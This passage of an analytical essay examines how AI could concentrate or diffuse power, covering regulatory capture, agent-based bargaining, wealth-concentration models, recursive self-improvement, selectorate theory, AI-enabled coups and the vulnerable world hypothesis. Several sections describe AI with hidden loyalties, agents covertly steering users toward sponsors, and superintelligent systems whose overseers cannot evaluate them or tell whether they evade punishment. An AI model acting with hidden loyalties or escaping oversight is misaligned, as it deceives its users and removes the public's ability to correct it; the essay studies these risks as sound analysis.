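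Stigler's claim that regulation "as a rule" serves the regulated industry was too strong. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas in the late 1970s and early 1980s, removing the kind of barriers to entry he had emphasised. Consumer, civil rights and environmental movements also won extensive new rules against industry opposition. Stigler found that states with longer rail journeys allowed heavier trucks, which he attributed to weaker opposition from railroads. Another explanation is that sparsely populated states would tend to have both long rail journeys and less danger from heavy trucks.

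The economist Sam Peltzman developed a more moderate version, in which regulators seek the compromise that wins them the most combined support from consumers and industry. On this view, better-informed consumers would move rules in their own favour without removing the industry's influence. Rules that serve the public can also protect large firms by accident. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his example of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms, which were meant to make banks safer but imposed costs that drove out many smaller ones. AI safety rules could similarly favour the largest laboratories, which lobby over those rules, even if legislators did not intend this.

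### Who runs the organisation

If the 10 million citizens do manage to organise, a few leaders may come to dominate them, a problem the sociologist Robert Michels described in *Political Parties* (1911). He studied European socialist parties, especially the German Social Democrats, because they were committed to democracy. He reasoned that if a few leaders came to dominate even these parties, the cause probably lay in organisation itself.

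Michels argued that thousands of party members cannot debate every decision, so they hand the work to full-time officials. The officials become better informed than the members and control the money and the party newspaper. Members grow dependent on the officials, who develop an interest in keeping their jobs. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. If the law holds, a citizens' coalition could check the five firms while most citizens had little say in what the coalition did.

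AI could weaken some of these causes. A member's agent could audit the accounts and follow every committee meeting, and members could vote on far more questions than they do now. But somebody would still choose which questions members vote on and how their agents vote by default. If nine in ten members keep the default, whoever sets it will win nearly every vote.

The iron law of oligarchy has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, examines one, the International Typographical Union. Two organised parties competed for office in the union, so members could replace their leaders with a rival group that was ready to take over. A coalition of agents might need a similar organised opposition, but its founders would have little reason to create one.

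### Agents that bargain and make pledges

So far the agents have only made it easier for each person to act separately. The main reply to Olson is that they could also make people's decisions depend on one another. Séb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) gives the fullest version of this reply. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were easy. It rarely is, because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier expects AI to greatly reduce these transaction costs.

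In his example, a factory wants to increase its emissions. The agents of 10,000 residents notice the proposal, form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting the pollution, without any resident having to attend a meeting. Shahidi and colleagues likewise expect agents to make it much easier to find out what people want, verify who they are and hold them to commitments. In a programme thesis for a British public research funder, Obadia (2026) also imagines agents that mobilise, negotiate and verify on people's behalf.

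The factory example avoids free riding because the coalition can pay its members and leave out everyone else. Pooling small claims would work the same way. If a court had ruled that the $10 charge was illegal and that each person could get the money back, agents could combine 10 million claims into a $100 million case. Joining would cost $1 and bring in $10, so even a selfish person would join.

Defeating the rule before it passes is harder, because people who do nothing to stop it also keep their $10. One solution is a pledge that binds only if enough others make it, which economists call an assurance contract. Suppose a $10 million campaign would certainly defeat the rule. Agents could ask everyone to pledge $2 and collect the money only if 5 million people agree. Nobody can lose $2 on a campaign that fails for lack of support, and if it goes ahead, each contributor is $8 better off.

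Some people may still free ride. One person's pledge changes the outcome only if exactly 4,999,999 others have pledged. If fewer have, the campaign fails anyway, and if more have, the person has paid $2 for something that would have happened without them. If each of the others is equally likely to pledge or refuse, there is about a 1 in 4,000 chance that the person's pledge is decisive, and about a one in two chance that enough others pledge without them. The expected gain from pledging is therefore $8/4,000, or a fifth of a cent, while the expected loss is about $1.

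The organisers could instead require all 10 million people to pledge $1. Refusing would then cost each person $9, so nobody could free ride, but one suspicious or unreachable person could stop the campaign. A lower threshold would make the plan less fragile but bring back free riding. Agents could also reward contributors, for example with a discount, which is one of Olson's selective incentives. Conditional pledges may still help a great deal in practice. A person with a little public spirit might risk $2 on a campaign that has enough support to win, but would not spend $50 to object alone.

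Krier's own proposals have a related problem with holdouts, people who demand an extreme price because the deal needs their consent. He suggests that homeowners facing a developer privately state the least they would accept. Software then combines their answers into one offer that pays everyone the same amount, so he thinks they would gain nothing by exaggerating. But suppose 99 homeowners would accept $10,000, one wants $50,000, and the developer can pay $3 million in total. The 100 minimums add up to only $1.04 million, but an equal payment that satisfies everyone has to be $50,000 each, or $5 million, so the deal fails. If the developer instead pays each homeowner their own stated minimum, they all have a reason to inflate it. Krier would discourage this by taxing people on the values they claim, which requires an authority that can collect the tax.

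### What the bargaining depends on

A threshold of 5 million pledges is of little use unless the organisers can tell 5 million people from one person with 5 million accounts. Shahidi and colleagues expect fake identities to become harder to detect as agents imitate humans better. Requiring a login helps only a little, because a banned user can open another account. A system that proves each user is a unique human, for example by scanning irises, would work better but needs mass adoption. Whoever ran it could also shut people out of the coalition.

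The coalition also has to enforce its agreements. Agents can place the $2 pledges in escrow, where a third party holds the money until the threshold is met. But Krier accepts that a court must be able to make a company pay if it breaks a promise. Government promises are harder to enforce, because a government can later take back what it sold and no higher authority will stop it. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would make this politically damaging. He also wants vouchers or free computing for people who cannot afford a good agent. His proposal relies on a working state and some deliberate redistribution, so it offers limited support for the claim that access alone is enough.

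Agents must be honest with their users about which causes to support as well as which products to buy. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A borrowed agent may work more smoothly on the platform but steer users towards what the platform wants. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* notes that a satisfied customer may be unable to tell whether an agent had an incentive to promote sponsored products. An agent whose owner benefits from the $10 rule could protect it without lying, by ranking it below the user's other concerns. Krier expects competition to drive out disloyal agents because switching will be easy, but users have to notice the disloyalty first, and few will investigate their agent over $10.

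The same technology gives the five firms little help with organising, since five executives can already meet easily. This counts in Krier's favour, because easier organising helps most where people could not organise before. But the firms can also use agents to break up the coalition. If 5.1 million people are ready to pledge and the threshold is 5 million, the firms need to keep 100,001 of them out. Paying each of them $20 would cost about $2 million and protect $100 million. Finding and paying that many people used to be impractical, but the fall in transaction costs that makes the coalition possible also makes this practical. A unanimous pledge would be even cheaper to defeat, since the firms would have to pay only one person not to sign.

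Even perfect bargaining may remove waste without changing who holds power. The oil quotas Stigler describes cost the public $5 billion and were worth $2.5 billion to the industry, so consumers could have paid the industry $3 billion a year to end them, and both sides would have been better off. The industry would still have collected that money from the public every year, because it already held the right being bargained over. Krier recognises that the starting rights affect who ends up rich, and that a poor farmer may sell cheaply because he needs the money now. He would settle some community questions by equal votes instead of payments, and he leaves the starting rights to democratic politics, which he calls slow and captured. He expects AI agents to improve that system, but until they do, the five firms would have an advantage in deciding what everyone else has to buy back.

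## Theories of how an actor could outgrow or stop needing everyone else

Citizens who lose to five firms this year can try again next year, partly because the firms are only somewhat stronger and still need workers and customers. AI could change both. A small advantage might compound until one actor had more capability than everyone else combined. Or an actor might use AI to replace the people it relies on, and could then ignore their objections even if it was no larger than its rivals.

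### How equal traders end up with one owner

An advantage can compound even when nobody cheats and nobody is more skilled. The yard-sale model, which the physicist Anirban Chakraborti introduced in 2002, is the simplest demonstration. A computer picks two traders at random, and they bet part of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin toss. The bet represents the small pricing mistakes people make when they trade.

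Suppose the stake is 20%. A trader with $100 who meets a richer one ends up with either $120 or $80, so the average result is still $100. But a win followed by a loss leaves $96, because the trader loses 20% of $120. A loss followed by a win also leaves $96. The logarithm of wealth captures this effect, since it turns repeated multiplication into addition. The poorer trader's log wealth changes on average by

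½ ln 1.2 + ½ ln 0.8 ≈ −0.02

in each round. Someone who starts with $100, is always the poorer party and wins exactly half of 100 rounds finishes with about $13. A richer opponent with $10,000 risks only 0.2% of their wealth on the same $20 bet, so a losing streak does much less damage.

*A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) gives a short proof that one trader eventually owns everything. When two traders with shares *a* and *b* of all wealth bet a stake *w*, the sum of their squared shares goes from a² + b² to a² + b² + 2w², averaged over the two possible results. The sum of everyone's squared shares, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration, therefore rises on average with every bet. Because this sum can never exceed 1, the stakes must eventually shrink to almost nothing, which happens only when one trader has nearly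 everything and the others have almost nothing left to bet. Each trader's chance of being the final owner equals their initial share of wealth.

Slightly favourable terms do not save the poorer trader. In Scientific American's *Is Inequality Inevitable?* (2019), the mathematician Bruce Boghosian considered a version in which the poorer side gains 20% when it wins and loses only 17% when it loses. It makes money on the average bet, but a win and a loss together still multiply its wealth by 0.996. Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel (2012), in *Yard-Sale exchange on networks*, gave a formula for how often the poorer side has to win to prevent concentration. If the stake is a fraction *f* of its wealth, the required probability is

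ln(1 − f) / [ln(1 − f) − ln(1 + f)]

To keep wealth from concentrating, the poorer trader would need about a 51% chance of winning when the stake is 5% of their wealth, 55% when it is 20% and 63% when it is 50%. Giving both traders the same AI adviser would leave their chances even, so wealth would still concentrate. The adviser would have to help the poorer trader more, and by a larger margin for larger stakes.

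The poorest traders also lose their wealth first. In a population of 1,000 with a 20% stake, Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel's formulas imply that the poorest lose nearly everything within about 50 rounds, while the second-richest lasts for tens of thousands. Competition among the leaders could therefore look healthy long after most people had dropped out. When traders can deal only with their neighbours, wealth collects around many locally rich traders instead of one, so nobody dominates the whole population. Most traders still have a neighbour who owns almost everything nearby.

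These models leave out most of an economy, including production and wages. One side's gain is always the other's loss, whereas ordinary trade can benefit both. Greenberg and Gao (2023), in *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*, concluded that such models need a more explicit economic structure to explain more. Boghosian reported that his group's extended version matched three decades of American wealth data to within a sixth of a percent, but it had three adjustable parameters, and a good fit doesn't rule out other causes. The yard-sale model is best taken as a counterexample to the idea that fair competition preserves an equal start, and it is not much use for predicting how quickly real fortunes will concentrate.

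The model also suggests that redistribution could prevent concentration. If everyone pays a fixed share of their wealth in tax and the proceeds are divided equally, no trader can fall to zero, so no single owner can emerge. But if richer traders are also more likely to win, a tiny group keeps a large share of the wealth when the tax is low. Boghosian's formula for that share is 1 minus the ratio of redistribution to the advantage of being rich. Using a slightly fuller version of the model, he estimated redistribution at 0.036 and the advantage at 0.050 for the United States in 2016, which would give the tiny group about 28% of the wealth.

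Economic growth can have a similar effect if it reaches poorer people. Liu, Lubbers and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation of a generalized asset exchange model with economic growth and wealth distribution*, added growth to the model and divided it among traders in proportion to their wealth raised to a power λ. A trader with 100 times as much wealth as another gets 100 times as much of the growth when λ is 1, but only 10 times as much when λ is 0.5. In their simulations, everyone gained and traders kept changing places in the wealth ranking when λ was below 1, but wealth concentrated when it was 1 or higher. Meta's promise of free AI for billions of people would tend to lower λ, while its auction for extra compute would tend to raise it. Which effect is larger may matter more than whether everyone has an account.

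### When AI improves itself

The yard-sale traders never get better at trading, but AI capability could compound through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that makes the next AI systems better. Zuckerberg writes in Meta's essay that any laboratory that refuses to let its AI direct a substantial amount of compute towards this will fall behind. He suggests that such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power, in which case a fraction of the world's compute could outweigh the rest.

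He doesn't say how large a fraction. Suppose it is 10%. A hundredfold gain makes those machines worth 1,000 units of ordinary compute, against 90 for everyone else, so their owner holds about 92% of the total. In general, an actor with a share *s* of the world's compute and an efficiency lead of *m* has an effective share of

s·m / (s·m + 1 − s)

| Share of machines | Twice as efficient | 10 times | 100 times |
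|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 30% | 46% | 81% | 98% |

An actor's lead over its rivals matters more than its total gain in efficiency if rivals can copy that gain. Zuckerberg says that AI innovations spread within months and that a two-month advantage is very valuable. If efficiency doubles at a steady pace and rivals catch up after two months, a hundredfold lead requires a doubling about every nine days. If a laboratory can hide its methods for a year, a doubling every 55 days is enough. An actor with 10% of compute needs a ninefold lead to match everyone else combined, which requires a doubling every 19 days with a two-month delay or every 115 days with a one-year delay. This supports Zuckerberg's warning about laboratories that keep their best models for themselves, because secrecy makes a decisive lead possible at a much slower rate of progress.

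Effective compute also differs from power, so the 92% is closer to a warning than a forecast. In the contest model used earlier for the lawyer example, a side with 92% of the resources wins 92% of the time if *r* is 1, but only about 77% of the time if *r* is 0.5. There is also a limit to how much extra thinking can speed up building a factory or testing a drug.

Zuckerberg considers whether several laboratories might achieve self-improvement at around the same time and check one another. He is not very confident in this, because he thinks it would require some of the systems to be benevolent and sees no clear reason to expect that. A balance would also depend on how fast the laboratories improve. If two equal laboratories double their efficiency every week and one starts a month earlier, it is about 20 times ahead. If they double every year, the same head start puts it only 6% ahead. Laboratories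 that reach self-improvement at about the same time are therefore most likely to balance one another when progress is slow, which is also when balance is least in danger. Even an exact tie would only balance the laboratories against one another. They might agree to divide the world's customers between them, and the customers would have no laboratory of their own to counter them.

His preferred answer is for people to direct the significant majority of intelligence towards their own goals. Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies would build so much compute that they could use enough for self-improvement to stay competitive and still commit most of it to people. But people might direct most of the machines without directing most of the intelligence. If 10% of the machines run a self-improving system that is 100 times as efficient as the rest, people direct 90% of the machines but only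 8% of the effective compute. For people to direct 80% of the effective compute, the self-improving system could run on only about a quarter of 1% of the machines, which is hard to reconcile with letting it direct a "substantial amount".

Laboratories could solve this by quickly giving people's agents the same improvements. The people with 90% of the machines would then have about 90% of the effective compute again, but they would rely on software that a self-improving AI designed and that few of them could inspect. Their compute would also be split among billions of uses, such as recipes, school lessons and small businesses, while the owner of the other 10% could devote all of it to one aim.

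The commitment is also hard to keep. If two laboratories have the same amount of compute, and one spends 10% of it on self-improvement while the other spends all of it, the second puts ten times as much compute into improving itself. Every laboratory would like its rivals to serve the public while it moves ahead. This is a collective action problem like those Olson described, except that this group is small enough to bargain. A deal might work if each laboratory could verify what the others' machines were doing. Zuckerberg asks laboratories to watch these systems closely and to coordinate if they see harmful behaviour, but he doesn't say who would check how laboratories divide their compute or punish one that cheated.

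### Why rulers need other people

In "These Parchment Barriers" (September 2026), Dean Ball starts from the argument that political power has always depended on the willing cooperation of soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers. AI may let a state use force, collect revenue and run its bureaucracy without them. Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies the future of free societies, but he writes here in his own name.

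Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), helps explain why it matters how many people a ruler needs. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A leader can reward the coalition with private goods, such as cash or lucrative jobs, or with public goods that benefit everyone.

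Suppose a ruler can spend $100 million either on a clean water system worth $1,000 to each citizen or on payments to the supporters the ruler depends on. A ruler with 1,000 supporters can pay them $100,000 each, which they would much prefer to clean water, but a ruler with a million supporters can pay them only $100 each, and they would rather have the water. Above 100,000 supporters, the payments fall below $1,000 each, so even an entirely selfish ruler builds the water system.

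AI could reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs. Suppose a government needs 500,000 soldiers and officials to function, and 500 people running AI systems can replace them. A ruler with $100 million to spend could then offer each of the 500 up to $200,000. They would also have a reason to stay loyal. A challenger would need only a few supporters too, so anyone who defected would probably not be chosen and could lose that income. Selectorate theory predicts that this fear lets the ruler pay supporters less and keep more of the money.

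Elections make the coalition large by law, since a leader needs about half of the votes, and AI doesn't change that. But election results bind leaders only if someone will remove those who lose. If the police and army do whatever the leader's AI tells them, the real winning coalition may be much smaller than the official one.

### Different ways to lose that leverage

In 2025 several groups of researchers published accounts of how AI could let an actor outgrow or stop needing everyone else. The researchers agree that people lose leverage when nobody needs their work, but they disagree about whether anyone has to plan this outcome and who ends up in charge.

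*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone planning it. The paper distinguishes explicit controls, such as votes and boycotts, from the implicit influence people have because economies, states and cultures cannot run without them. Implicit influence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. Companies, for example, serve ordinary people largely because those people have wages to spend. About 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending.

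If AI does the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officials may fall behind its rivals. Each decision to replace people may be sensible for whoever makes it, but states with little need for their citizens' taxes may come to resemble oil-rich "rentier" states, which depend less on their citizens' cooperation. People could become much richer while losing their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues called relative disempowerment. In their more extreme scenario, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

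They also considered the hope that the economy, the state and culture would check one another, and replied that influence can work in either direction. A state can regulate tobacco companies, but tobacco companies also spent decades using their money to shape government policy and public attitudes. Relying on one system to correct another can also put more strain on the one doing the correcting. If benefits replace wages, for example, people have an income again but depend more on whoever controls the government. Since the pressure to replace people affects every system at once, there may be no unaffected system to correct the others.

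*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is named after the resource curse, the tendency of some governments with large oil revenues to neglect their people. Drago and Laine worry mainly about the incentives of powerful humans. A government invests in schools and a company trains its staff partly because each expects a return, and both would have less reason to do so if AI provided that return instead. Kulveit and colleagues also consider that AI systems might take over the decisions, so that even the owners gradually lose control. Drago and Laine's remedy is closer to Zuckerberg's, since they want to spread AI that makes people more useful instead of AI that replaces them.

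*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, deals with deliberate seizures of power. A head of state could staff the military with AI that is loyal to him personally. A company's leaders could build hidden loyalties into a system that others then adopt, or could keep a dangerous capability for themselves. In each case, a few people could do what once required thousands of others to obey them. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar pointed out that launching a coup, invading a country and running Amazon now require many willing people, which limits how extreme such projects can become.

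Preventing the plots in *AI-Enabled Coups* would not be enough to prevent the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though it might stop somebody from taking advantage of it. If a government automated its army simply to save money, for example, inspectors looking for secret loyalties would find nothing wrong, but the next leader would inherit an army that cannot refuse an order.

Hadshar expects some mixture of the two, along with damage to people's ability to understand events. She told Qureshi that she does not expect anyone to take away the vote in a country like the United States. Instead, parties might use biased AI to choose candidates who suit the technology companies. The candidates would compete to offer the best benefits to people without jobs, while a small group decided foreign policy and investment. Voters might be quite content because they would be getting richer.

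Dean Ball shares this concern in his essay, but he doesn't think spreading power as widely as possible is the answer. His title comes from Madison, who doubted that "parchment barriers", limits on power that exist only on paper, could stop people from seizing more of it. Ball points out that the American founders often compared balanced power to a solar system, in which moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun. In that picture, power has centres, and their pull on one another keeps them in place.

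Ball opposes control by one company or oligopoly, and also a world where any malicious individual can easily harm thousands of people. He wants individuals to keep broad control over their AI, even if that means somewhat less security and growth. But he thinks a small category of risks requires collective action, and that new institutions will have to trace high-stakes AI actions to a responsible person or organisation. He and Zuckerberg both want a balance of power that favours individuals, but Ball thinks people have to establish and preserve it, while Zuckerberg expects much of it to follow from distributing AI widely.

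### Checks that fail together

Courts, legislatures and the press might still catch abuses that the public misses. Separate checks are useful partly because they tend to fail at different times. If three checks each miss a fifth of all abuses and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same abuse in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always make the same mistakes, all three miss it in 20% of cases, so the second and third checks add nothing.

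*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that extreme differences in ability could turn the first situation into the second. Its example of working checks is a central bank. The bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can question its leaders, compare inflation with the target and eventually replace those who fail. A weakness in one kind of oversight does not stop the others from working.

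Rost then imagines a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government, such as verifying treaties. Legislators cannot follow its reasoning or judge its explanations, and they may not be able to tell whether a bad result was its fault. They also don't know whether it could evade punishment. These checks all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the AI for themselves, so they weaken together. He says the same of public justification and citizens' power to contest decisions. Other safeguards, such as the ability to shut the system down and limits on its role, fail for separate reasons.

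He assumes that the AI is trying to do its job, so the problem does not depend on bad intentions. But he considers only one such AI and acknowledges that several with different objectives might check one another. A rival system could explain a suspicious decision to legislators, much as an opposing expert witness does in court. This is one of the better arguments for having many AIs, but legislators would still have to decide which system is right. That will be hard if they can't understand either argument or if the two systems share a flaw, as Bostrom feared.

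Speed can make checks fail together in the same way, even when the gap in ability is smaller. Hadshar told Qureshi that existing checks evolved over centuries to work at human speed. A court, a newspaper and a legislative committee may each be able to stop a power grab that takes six months, but all of them are too slow to stop one that takes six days.

### What could preserve people's leverage

The theories of lost dependence assume that people do not stop the process while they still can. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that this is unrealistic. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that worsens the danger but few of the forces that would limit it, such as protest, political conflict and differences in how quickly countries adopt AI. People also act on their expectations. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making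 customers withdraw their money. A widespread belief that AI will make workers powerless could likewise cause strikes or new laws years before it came true.

If AI takes 20 years to replace most workers, they will have leverage for much of that time. The order of replacement also matters. Port and power workers might be able to win strong guarantees if they acted early, but a government that had already automated its police would have less reason to honor those guarantees. Slow change also makes it harder to agree on when to act, because no single year looks like an emergency. Hadshar adds that the people best able to resist may be making a lot of money from AI and may not want to. Jedlička's argument is a good reason to doubt that people will gradually become powerless without a fight, but it is much weaker evidence about who would win. He also expects that the conflict itself could be among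 the largest disruptions.

Rival suppliers are another possible safeguard, because a legislature or newspaper cut off by one could turn to another. Hadshar is wary of putting all advanced AI development into a single institution, and she and the philosopher Will MacAskill prefer an international body that contracts with several competing developers. But competition helps less when the goal is for suppliers to refuse a would-be dictator. If each of five companies has an independent 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is 59%. More suppliers make it easier for both the dictator and the opposition to get AI, and they don't make the dictator depend on ordinary people again.

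Owning part of the AI economy could replace some of the income and influence people now get from work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income could let people share in growth, but they expect people to have less say in economic decisions. The current distribution of wealth would not spread those gains widely. Greenberg and Gao cite figures showing that the poorer half of Americans held 1.1% of household wealth in 2013, while the richest 1% held 35.5%. If AI profits replaced wages and followed the same distribution, the poorer half would receive about one cent of each dollar of profit.

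A government could instead give every citizen an equal share, perhaps one they could not sell in a bad year. Shares with votes would protect citizens better than a monthly payment, because citizens could use them to replace a company's directors. But millions of small shareholders would have the same trouble organising as the opponents of the $10 rule, and they would depend on courts to protect their property. Ownership could therefore be a fairly good check on companies, but a poor one on a government that no longer needed its citizens and could cancel their shares.

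The most direct replacement for a soldier who refuses an illegal order is an AI that refuses it. The AI could be better in some ways, since nobody can bribe it or threaten its family, and it would not get used to cruelty over a long war. But soldiers have to be persuaded or frightened separately, whereas thousands of copies of one model will probably all make the same choice, and whoever can retrain that model can remove every refusal at once. To preserve a similar check, a country might use models from several developers and require more than one branch of government to approve any change to them. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden loyalties in the models. Hadshar considers such audits useful but warns that they could only make a power grab less likely by one group and more likely by another.

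An AI that obeys the law also has to know what the law requires and what is happening. After a disputed election, two people may claim to be president and give opposite orders. A commander could feed the AI false reports of an armed uprising to make an illegal attack look like a lawful defence. Human soldiers face these problems too, but they can check what they are told by calling their families or looking outside, and they may reach different conclusions from one another.

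## Why an even spread of power can still end in disaster

Even if these safeguards stop any person, company or government from dominating the others, people still might not be safe, because somebody can do enormous damage without dominating anyone. The technology newsletter Platformer criticised Zuckerberg for recasting AI safety as a question of how power is distributed, when the older question was whether people can control the systems they build. A balance of power might not settle that question, and it could leave many people able to cause a catastrophe.

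### A million small chances

Imagine that a million people have a tool that could cause a catastrophe, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it that way in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

With ten people, the same individual risk gives a total risk of 0.001%, and with ten million people it gives more than 99.99%. To bring the total for a million people down to 1%, each person's chance would have to be about one in 100 million. Everyone in this example has the same power, so the danger comes from the number of people who have it.

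Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and technologies can't be uninvented. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade.

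The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. The claim that checks and balances will emerge depends on people having varied motives, and many of its supporters distrust the policing that would let states reliably stop lawbreakers.

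The world was lucky that nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Only nine states have such weapons. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some glass and a piece of metal were enough to make one. No government could have confiscated all the glass and metal, and extortionists, nihilists or people who wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilization unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. He treats this as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

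In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg replies that physical components will be easier to control than knowledge. This fits nuclear weapons, where much of the physics became public while the materials stayed scarce. Bostrom similarly suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis as a service instead of letting anyone buy the machine. Such controls work if a dangerous technology needs at least one ingredient that is rare and traceable. They would have failed for a weapon made from glass and batteries, and a superintelligence might find ways to do without the rare ingredient.

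Zuckerberg also expects defenders to have more compute than attackers, and sometimes better models. If defenders stop 90% of attempts, the 63% risk from a million people falls to about 10%, and if they stop 99%, it falls to 1%. With ten million people, defenders would have to stop 99.9% to keep the risk at 1%, so they have to keep improving as more people get access.

He writes that the defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources". He mainly means the police and the military, so he would protect against misuse by deliberately keeping the state more powerful, even though individuals are also supposed to check it. The two aims are compatible if courts and elections can restrain the state, but then safety depends on those institutions as well as on access to AI.

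On biological and chemical risks, Zuckerberg says that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is little money in it. This record is some evidence that few people want to cause such harm. But Bostrom notes that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and if a lack of skill held such groups back, AI could provide that skill. Zuckerberg would change strategy if harmful cases began to appear, but waiting for them is reasonable only if the first ones are likely to be small.

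A terrible attack would still fall well short of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction also has to explain why nobody could intervene, adapt or survive. Bostrom's hypothesis requires much less than extinction, because his threshold includes disasters from which humanity could recover.

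### Mistakes by people who mean well

Even if everyone means well, the more people who are able to do something harmful, the more likely it is that one of them will mistakenly think it's a good idea. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly saying that they could do little harm and would provide "a touch of home". Many other people could have introduced them and hadn't, but after Austin did, rabbits soon destroyed large areas of farmland.

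Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, modelled this situation. Each of *N* people estimates the value of an action to everyone, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is actually harmful and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

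1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A person acting alone makes the mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 50% in a group of four and 97% in a group of 20. Whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which becomes less accurate as the group grows, even though the average estimate tends to become more accurate.

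If 20 laboratories have similar models that would be harmful to release with open weights, and each decides independently whether to do so, one of them will probably release its model, and the other 19 can't recall it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They might pool their evidence first, or act only if they expect a large benefit. In one version of the model, where harmful and beneficial actions are equally common, the best threshold for the expected benefit rises from 0.54 when two people could act to 1 when four could. Following the principle requires people to recognise the situation and hold back, rather than pursue their own interests and rely on others to push back.

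AI agents could make it easier to compare evidence, but they might also reduce the number of independent judgements. If all 20 laboratories rely on the same AI's assessment, the chance of a mistaken release might fall from 97% back to 16%, although a wrong assessment would mislead all of them at once.

Requiring everyone's consent would create the opposite problem. If any one of 20 people can block a beneficial action, the most pessimistic of them decides whether it happens. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. More checks can therefore prevent some disasters but block the agreements needed to prevent others.

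### When attack and defence both improve

We have so far assumed that defenders stop a fixed share of attacks, but AI would change that share. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and software attacks in which attackers and defenders both invest more. The results suggest that growing investment helps attackers when both sides start with little and helps defenders once both have a lot.

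A simple example shows how this could happen with software. A program has ten serious flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them with the same AI. Each side finds any given flaw with probability *q*. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender has missed, which has a probability of

1 − [1 − q(1 − q)]^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
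|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

The two sides are equally capable in every row. At first, better tools mostly reveal flaws that the other side hasn't found, and the attacker needs only one. As the tools keep improving, the defender finds nearly every flaw, so the attacker has little left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the first effect gap exploitation and the second defensive saturation. They compare both to building a wall, where covering a whole border is much more than twice as useful as covering half of it. France did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, and Germany's successful plan in the Second World War exploited that gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

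This supports Zuckerberg's cybersecurity example in the long run, when he expects AI to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. But it also means that giving everyone the same tool could make attacks easier for a while. The table's figures hold only if defenders fix every flaw they find. If a tenth of those flaws stay open because people haven't installed updates, the attacker's chance in the 99% row rises from 9% to 68%. Naam also thinks defenders have the long-term advantage in software, but he expects intrusions to get worse first because attackers adapt faster.

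Defenders may never catch up in some kinds of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that their pattern applies to missile defence. If interceptors stop 90% of missiles, an average of one missile gets through in an attack of ten. In an attack of 100, an average of ten get through, even if the defender also has ten times as many interceptors.

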